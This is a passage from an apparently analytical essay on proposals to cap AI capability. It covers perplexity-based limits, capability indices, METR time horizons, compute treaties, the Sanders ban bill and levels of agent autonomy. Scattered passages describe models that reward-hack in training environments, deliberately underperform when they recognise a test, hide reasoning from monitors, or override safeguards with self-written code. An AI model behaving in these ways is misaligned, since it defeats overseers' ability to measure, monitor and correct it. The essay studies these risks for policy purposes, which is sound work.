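Pachocki mainly argues that individual tests go out of date, while this number has tracked general progress for years and reflects abilities that nobody has thought to test. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He thinks that as early as 2027, AI could produce many advances in pretraining so quickly that research on alignment and monitoring couldn't keep up. He therefore calls for common limits, which would use other measurements alongside perplexity. His example of a milestone for passing the first limit is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

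Recent models are close to that range. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. Another improvement of the same size would bring the loss to about 0.70. Yet the proposal does not define the milestone for passing the limit or specify who would verify it, according to Reuters reporting cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

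Any particular limit would be partly a guess. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He also points out that text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much. As loss nears this minimum, smaller reductions will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A series of limits at equal intervals of loss would therefore permit larger and larger jumps in ability.

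A more practical difficulty is that laboratories divide text into tokens differently, so their losses can't be compared directly. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another divides it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second looks worse. Dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes would fix this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested such a measure. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, which was directly comparable with OpenAI's losses only because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and divided text the same way. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for its first Claude model to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2,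 but nobody can tell from these numbers whether Claude predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

The largest gap in the measure is reasoning. A model that has to give the product of 47 and 86 immediately may well get it wrong. If it first writes down that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, it only has to add them to get 4,042. The written steps give it more computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results. Perplexity doesn't measure this benefit, because the tester scores the model's prediction of each token in a fixed text and gives it no chance to write notes first. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks, can teach a model to use such steps much better, but the developer measures the pretraining loss before that stage.

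Kaplan made this point the first of his three objections when he replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's capability index, where higher is better:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Thezvi notes that pretraining at OpenAI barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a perplexity limit might have missed most of the progress in that period. But 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's loss has fallen about four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a comparable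 acceleration in capability scores.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. They normally compete to lower it, but a ceiling would give them a reason to keep it high. A developer could raise the measured loss without weakening the final product by changing how it finishes pretraining, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of the test text drift away from the training data. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing by doing this. The manipulation might not even be deliberate, since engineers choosing between two equally good methods would have a reason to pick the one with the higher loss.

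The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, each with its own way of scoring success. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, heavy training can teach a model to raise its score by any means available. As evidence that larger pretrained models are safer, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. From smallest to largest, the models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67.

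This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly admits. It covers only four models, all from one company, and the best-behaved one was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Better pretraining also creates a risk, because better-pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models can improve too. His first objection is much stronger than his third, since it rests on published figures for models that people have used for years. That first objection is mainly a reason not to use perplexity alone, and Pachocki had already listed it as a weakness and asked for other measurements alongside perplexity.

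### Test scores

Tests measure the finished system, including what it learned through reinforcement learning. The simplest score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, but a single test soon stops being useful. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and a ceiling of 95% would never have restricted any model. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

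An index avoids this by combining many tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that it places models and tests on the same scale. In a standard version of the method, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a model's ability and a question's difficulty:

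Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here, s is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With s = 1, a model whose ability is two points above the difficulty has an 88% chance. Because the method estimates all these values together, not every model has to take every test, and harder tests can replace older ones that have become too easy.

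Kaplan prefers an index of this kind to perplexity partly because it is harder to manipulate. A developer that wants a low score generally has to sell a worse product or lie about it. This is an advantage, but a developer could still get a low score without doing either. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to interpreting published scores, explains that a score applies to a combination of the model, its settings, the software around it and the method of marking. A developer could submit a model with little time to think and no tools, then sell it with more time and tools. Customers could also add better tools after the test.

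Differences in test settings already complicate comparisons between the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one. A ceiling of 178 would forbid Claude Fable 5.2 and allow GPT-6.2 Astra, even though their order might change under equal conditions.

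Outsiders can't easily check the index either. In *Epoch AI*, hugobowne writes that Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal tests and that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Publishing the tests would let others repeat them, but developers could then train on the questions, or train a model to fail them. A government using such an index would probably need its own secret tests and a rule that lets testers use every setting the developer can. Even then, a model that recognised a test might deliberately underperform, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase.

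The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that no existing measure of AI progress has equal steps like those on a thermometer. A ten-point gain could be a large advance in one part of a scale and a small one in another. This matters little for a fixed ceiling, which requires only that stronger models score higher. It is a bigger problem for a limit on the speed of progress, such as Goldstein's argument calls for, because a regulator would have to say how much ability a point represents.

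When the funder Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better tests, it said that rules based on capability depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to play that role. Models have since become harder to test. This is clearest in the measure that was meant to have no upper limit.

### Time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same ones. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* describes how METR fits a curve to the results to find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model completed 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks, for example, the usual S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale would put its time horizon at 16 hours. Those hours measure how long the work takes a person, and the model may finish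 it in minutes.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the latest public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. If a government had set a ceiling of 40 hours, one working week, in November, the best public models would at that rate reach it in about two months.

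A ceiling in hours is easier to understand than a loss of 0.70, and voters could reasonably debate whether machines should do a week's work alone. The number is imprecise, though. Understanding AI described one estimate of 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ. At the current pace, that is more than four months of progress. METR's measure is therefore much better for judging how fast AI is improving than for deciding whether a particular model has exceeded a ceiling.

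METR's results also depend on which tasks it includes. Witkin points out that the original tasks all had solutions a computer could mark, that none involved working with or against other agents, and that few penalised mistakes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* covers the company's own research work, where conditions are messier. It estimates that by October the company's agents were completing 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a horizon of about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

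Naam is probably right for many uses, but the lower figure isn't necessarily better for a safety limit. A program can check whether an attacker has broken into a computer network, and the attacker can try again after a failure. In those respects, hacking is closer to METR's tasks than to a research project in a large company. A ceiling based on office work could allow a system that was already very dangerous as a hacker.

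Models did worse on the parts of METR's new tests that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and warn that capability is getting harder to measure. One reason is cost, since timing a person on a 100-hour task means paying a specialist for two and a half weeks, and a reliable average takes several specialists. The tasks that are hardest to mark automatically also need an expert to judge every attempt.

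A developer could stay under a ceiling set in hours by dividing the work among several agents. Twenty agents, each with a ten-hour horizon, might complete a 200-hour project if a simple program handed out the pieces and checked the results. Tests of the whole system would catch this only if the testers knew how customers would assemble it. A time horizon is also an imperfect measure of autonomy because it combines skill with persistence, so autonomy needs separate tests.

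Testers need access to unreleased models, which few organisations have. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR has about 30 staff and gets its money mainly from philanthropists, but receives free computing credits from the AI companies whose models it tests. That arrangement is tolerable for research, but if METR's result could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market, a government would have good reason to pay for the testing itself.

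### Using several measures together

Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he also wants a delay before a laboratory uses a new model to help develop its successor. He proposes ways to track AI progress but doesn't set a ceiling, because he gives no number at which development should stop.

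A ceiling on capability could combine limits on training compute, loss and test results. A regulator could use a low compute threshold, which it would have to reduce every year, to decide which models to examine. A rapid fall in loss during training could trigger a pause for tests, and the results would determine whether the developer could continue. If crossing any one limit were enough to stop a model, a developer could not avoid the ceiling by shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But such a rule would also cause more false alarms. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 because of its loss, even though o3 was more capable.

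Tests of whether a model can evade monitors may be the most useful part of Kaplan's list, because they bear directly on the first threshold that Altman and Brockman propose. In such a test, one model tries to complete a forbidden side task while another model, or a person, watches for it. The result depends on both the model's ability and the monitor's quality. A limit based on these tests would let a developer with better monitoring build a more capable system. It would also tighten if models learned to hide their reasoning, even if their loss and scores on other tests stayed the same.

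## Could a ceiling be enforced?

Once governments have chosen a measure of capability, they still have to find and stop developers who exceed the limit. Most enforcement plans start with specialised AI chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, and they are expensive and come from very few factories, whereas algorithms are easy to copy and hide.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Its four authors, who include Barnett, all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet and describe their numbers as guesses for negotiators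 to revise.

### A treaty built around chips

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Each could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the agreement day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, could accept the rules through a separate arrangement, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

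The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build it. An accuser would only have to prove how much computation the developer used.

The main limit is 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a thousandth of Aguirre's ceiling and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Scher and colleagues set it below what the best models of 2025 used, partly to leave room for improvements in algorithms. The last column below shows how long each amount of computation would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed. Any larger cluster would have to be in an inspected data centre.

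| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer needs approval and must accept monitoring | A week to two years |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned | Over ten weeks |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions | Over two years |

Before a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to report all its code and data and estimate the computation required. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

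This arrangement would give each government strong assurance about what the other was doing. It would also let either one block the other's medium-sized projects by refusing to sign, and give each side's inspectors access to commercially valuable code. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leaks and propose access logs and a ban on removing data from the site.

Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Each country would update its register of clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. It would have to count broken chips as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

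To find undeclared chips, intelligence and police agencies would compare sales records and electricity use, and follow up on whistleblowers' reports. The council could also approve inspections of suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because each side would assume the other was hiding chips.

Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the declared data centres to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of this checking, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

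Better algorithms would gradually defeat a limit on computation, so the treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments could track them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. An unfamiliar algorithm in a monitored training run would be evidence of forbidden research.

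The design is probably weakest at stopping research that needs little hardware. Barnett's own study of compute caps found that researchers developed many important ideas with very little of it. A small group could secretly do the same under the treaty, and chip inspectors would have little chance of noticing.

People could keep using existing AI models. Developers could train small models freely, and the technical body could authorise larger runs, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

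Arms control provides precedents for many of these measures. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Under the START I treaty, which they signed in 1991, inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. Scher and colleagues claim only that such precedents show the measures are feasible, and the precedents don't support a stronger claim. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring them, and Scher and colleagues think a single such failure with superintelligence could be fatal.

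### What governments lose by waiting

Governments could set up parts of this system now. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded 35 possible measures by how ready the technology was. Fifteen faced no technological hurdle, including tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres. Twelve needed significant work. The other eight, such as chips that securely report their own location, had no working prototype.

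A blanket halt would therefore be easier to enforce than a selective one, because an inspector can confirm that a chip has no power much more easily than work out what it is calculating. But switching chips off would take away the AI services that people already use, and the treaty is much easier to accept if people can keep those services.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Chip factories are large, expensive and fragile, so rival countries could easily check that they had stopped. But the plan gets less useful the longer governments wait, because it would not remove chips already in use. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years.

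*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on the drawbacks of delay, lists 15 developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI. Barnett considers four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. For example, a state that refuses inspections might later accept them, but a better training method can't be withdrawn once it is widely known.

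Enforcement would change most once somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models (the numbers that make up each model) take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Inspectors can concentrate on large data centres until such a model exists, but after that they would have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy.

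Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor. By that definition, part of the window may already have closed. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). If today's models can substantially help to develop more dangerous ones, a treaty that let people run them without restriction would leave open a route to stronger models. The shortage of people with the skills for forbidden research would also matter much less.

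Barnett argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. This is a good argument for cheap preparations but a weaker one for an immediate halt, because the same uncertainty would have justified a halt in almost any recent year. Barnett's recommendations are modest. He wants governments to track chips, fund research on monitoring and require developers to report what their models can do. He would also encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres.

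These measures would be useful even to a government that only wanted to slow AI down or require safety tests. The three papers have overlapping authors at one institute, so their agreement that chips are important is not independent confirmation.

### The ban bill

The most ambitious attempt to write a ceiling into American law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules.

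After that, a company could develop advanced AI only if it held a federal charter, and regulators would be entitled to inspect all its systems and premises and to question its employees, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Executives who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction, though Barnett's point about copies applies here too.

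The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which today's best models arguably do. The bill itself covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

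The bill's list of warning signs may matter more than this definition. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The first of the six traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current systems, and notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

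Casar told reporters that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but the bill's wording does little to guarantee that. The magazine's criticism seems right about the drafting. Congress could fix this by specifying how much a system must speed up research before the ban applies, though regulators would then have to measure the speed-up. Some supporters might want the ban to cover current products, since many of them think current systems are already too dangerous.

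The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress from the start, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

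Casar now wants the next Congress to pass a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, and thinks some Republicans might support it. Two bipartisan bills already before the House would do less. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to remain able to shut down their most powerful models. Neither bill would limit how capable a model can be.

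### Pauses without a law

Without a law, the laboratories' limits have been voluntary, and much shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind. OpenAI temporarily paused training in September 2026, and Anthropic's measures were a six-week delay and a 14-day waiting period.

The companies had promised more than this. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office on 3 September, quotes commitments by Meta and OpenAI to stop developing systems that they could not make safe, and a similar commitment by Anthropic from 2023. It says that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honour them. OpenAI's pause suggests that this was too sweeping, but a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses.

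Some people in the industry want governments to act. On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the chief executives of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on global safety rules. Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November, and there is also a staff petition titled "Pacing the Frontier". Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the ban bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

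This support could help enforce a law as well as pass it. A ban on research would depend heavily on insiders willing to report violations, and employees who publicly ask for limits seem more likely than most to report them.

### Countries that refuse to join

The usual objection to an American ceiling is that China would carry on. Scher and colleagues largely agreed in 2025, estimating that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they estimated that the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

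They propose restricting the supply of chips. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and would face sanctions if they tried to build superintelligence. Countries that joined would get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This would probably work for at least several years, because few other countries could build a competitive AI industry if the United States and China both opposed it. Enforcement would become harder if chip-making spread to more countries or if more governments stopped aligning themselves with either power.

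It is much less clear that the two powers would agree. Sanders points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their hostility, but Reagan wanted a treaty, and Trump has rejected international regulation of AI. The ban bill would direct the US government to seek agreements abroad, but the American ban wouldn't depend on getting them. If nobody else joined, the six-month estimate suggests that the American ban would achieve little unless researchers used the time very well.

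### Released models and hidden clusters

A treaty could not recall models that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept this and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP to prevent large modifications.

That limit would be difficult to enforce on small clusters. Sixteen H100s outside any inspected data centre could reach it in about ten weeks, and an owner with a particular harmful use in mind might need far less training. The reply is that the treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, which modest changes to an old model are unlikely to produce. This is reasonable as long as the released models are weak, but it becomes less convincing with every stronger model that a company publishes before a treaty takes effect.

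Developers could also divide a large training run among many small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. If they worked together as efficiently as a single data centre, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week. The treaty would count linked clusters as one, so the scheme would be illegal, but somebody would have to detect it. Long-distance connections would slow training, though companies and independent groups continue to publish ways to reduce the slowdown.

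Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces. He concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic. Lowering the maximum size would bring more universities and small businesses under inspection. Together, these measures could make hidden training slower and more expensive, though not impossible, and a project that needed a hundred sites would have many more chances to be caught.

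A secret government project would be harder to deal with, because states have money, military sites and intelligence agencies. Inspectors could look for unusual power supplies or notice that well-known researchers had disappeared from public life. But a government might refuse to let its rivals into a military data centre even if it was hiding nothing. The START inspections show that enemies can agree to intrusive checks on their weapons. Satellites can't photograph algorithms, though, and computations are harder to count than missiles.

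This monitoring could itself be dangerous, because a government that controlled every large cluster and tracked AI researchers would have new means of repression. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their reply will convince people who already expect superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts that will see a certain harm from the surveillance and only a speculative benefit.

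### Antitrust law

Companies that agreed on a ceiling among themselves could violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

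Public statements in favour of slowing down are weak evidence of a secret agreement between companies. The common limits Pachocki proposed would be easier to challenge, because customers could argue that the companies had coordinated to withhold better products.

The best answer to the antitrust objection is for Congress to put the ceiling in a statute. A company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors, and the ceiling would also bind companies that would never have joined a voluntary scheme. Until then, regulators could explain what kinds of cooperation they would accept. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance. Guidance could make it safer to share test results or warnings about dangerous behaviour. It would give less protection to an agreement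 to stop at a certain level of capability, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

### Sabotage instead of inspection

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on threats instead of a treaty. As Barnett and colleagues summarise it, states would deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage such projects. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would also use export controls and tighter security to keep the technology from rogue actors.

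Enforcing a ceiling through the threat of sabotage would not require rivals to trust each other or admit each other's inspectors. A government that refused to sign any agreement could still decide that a large training run was not worth the risk of an attack. Sabotage is therefore a more plausible means of enforcement than a treaty as long as Washington rejects international rules.

But the threat works only if each side can see what the other is building and knows roughly what would provoke an attack. Without an agreed threshold, a nervous government might attack an ordinary commercial project, or wait until a dangerous one had finished. Sabotage could also wreck a data centre but leave a copy of the model intact somewhere else.

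Goldstein's bargaining argument also suggests that a country expecting to fall behind has a reason to strike early, and the country it strikes may treat the attack as an act of war. Inspections could reduce that danger by showing each side that the other is not about to pull ahead.

Scher and colleagues' treaty would let members use force to disrupt a project as a last resort. It would also gather chips in known places, partly to make a threat to disable them credible. Without a treaty, a country threatened with sabotage would want to scatter its chips among secret or heavily defended sites, where inspectors would struggle to find them if the two sides later agreed to a ceiling.

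## Can autonomy be limited separately?

Unlike a capability ceiling, a limit on autonomy would let developers build very capable systems but restrict what those systems do without a person's approval. A strong model could still find a software flaw or plan a factory, but a person would decide whether to act on the result. This limit would not require chip inspections, but someone would have to define autonomy and check it.

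In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

### One job at five levels

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy and name each after the user's role. They follow one request through all five levels, in which a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, its tools and the computer stay the same at every level. The hours in the table are illustrative and assume that the user would need 20 hours to do the job alone.

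| User's role | What the agent does | Where the user's time goes | Hours before the report is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports on request, completes lines of code | Planning, reading, analysis and writing | 14 |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports | Editing the plan, forming hypotheses, analysing data | 8 |
| Consultant | Plans and does the work, stopping to ask for direction | Commenting on the plan, choosing what to pursue, checking references | 3 |
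| Approver | Does the work, stopping only at obstacles and at steps the user listed in advance | Supplying passwords, confirming the report's format | 0.5 |
| Observer | Does everything and keeps a log | Watching the log, if anything | 0 |

The user spends less time at each successive level, and on different things. A user acting as a consultant can object to the research questions before the agent collects any data, but an approver can't, because the agent picks the questions and datasets and asks only for a password and a decision about format. If it picked a misleading dataset, the mistake would reach the final report even though a person had approved every step the agent asked about. A law that required human approval would have to specify which decisions the person must see.

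An observer can only read the log or press an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of this level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed simulations and for work so complex that a person's corrections would make the result worse.

One proposal is for an independent body to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool would have to renew it. To find the level, testers would first run the agent with no help, then add approvals, then advice, until it passed a set of tasks. But an agent that fails alone because it is weak would get the same low rating as one that stops to ask because its developers told it to, and a better model could suddenly make the weak agent fully autonomous.

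### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank AI systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model decides, and want developers to stop before the highest level. All four authors work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's answer. At the next, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. Above that, it chooses which tools to run, and one level higher it decides whether to carry on to another step. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond any constraints set in advance.

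The argument depends mainly on that last step. As long as developers control which code an agent can run, they can block dangerous actions, such as contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can act in ways nobody foresaw, and perhaps override a safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values that people attach to agents, including privacy, efficiency and truthfulness, and concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as users give up control. Errors also accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

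Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a strong reason to keep people in charge of decisions that are rare, grave and slow enough to check, but a much weaker reason to have someone approve thousands of small software repairs.

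Mitchell and colleagues' claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit seems too strong, since they list efficiency among the benefits that can grow with autonomy. They also base their case on a review of what companies and researchers have written about agents, and did not measure harm. Their definition is hard to apply to ordinary coding agents, which write and run code all day. If a sandbox counts as a constraint set in advance, most of these products would be acceptable; otherwise, Mitchell and colleagues are opposing some of the most popular AI products on the market. The first reading is probably closer to what they want, since they favour semi-autonomous systems with clear boundaries and reliable ways for people to override them.

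### Counting unsupervised actions

A regulator could turn this preference into a numerical limit. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person's involvement. Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, worries that although searching the web or writing a document is harmless, nobody can be sure that thousands of such actions, chosen to achieve a goal, will be harmless together. Regulators can't observe everything that such a plan might affect, but they can ask the developer to list the actions available to the agent, and the agent can count how many it takes.

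In its simplest form, the rule is:

An agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk.

Each type of agent would have its own limit on how many actions it could take in sequence. The count could leave out internal reasoning and include only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a message or moving a robot arm. An agent that reached its limit would have to shut down or continue under careful supervision. Developers would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence from shorter sequences.

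Osogami would keep limits on training compute but considers them insufficient, because agents gain much of their ability from inference compute, the computation a finished model uses while it works on a problem. Limiting inference compute as well might seem the obvious answer. Osogami rejects it for four reasons:

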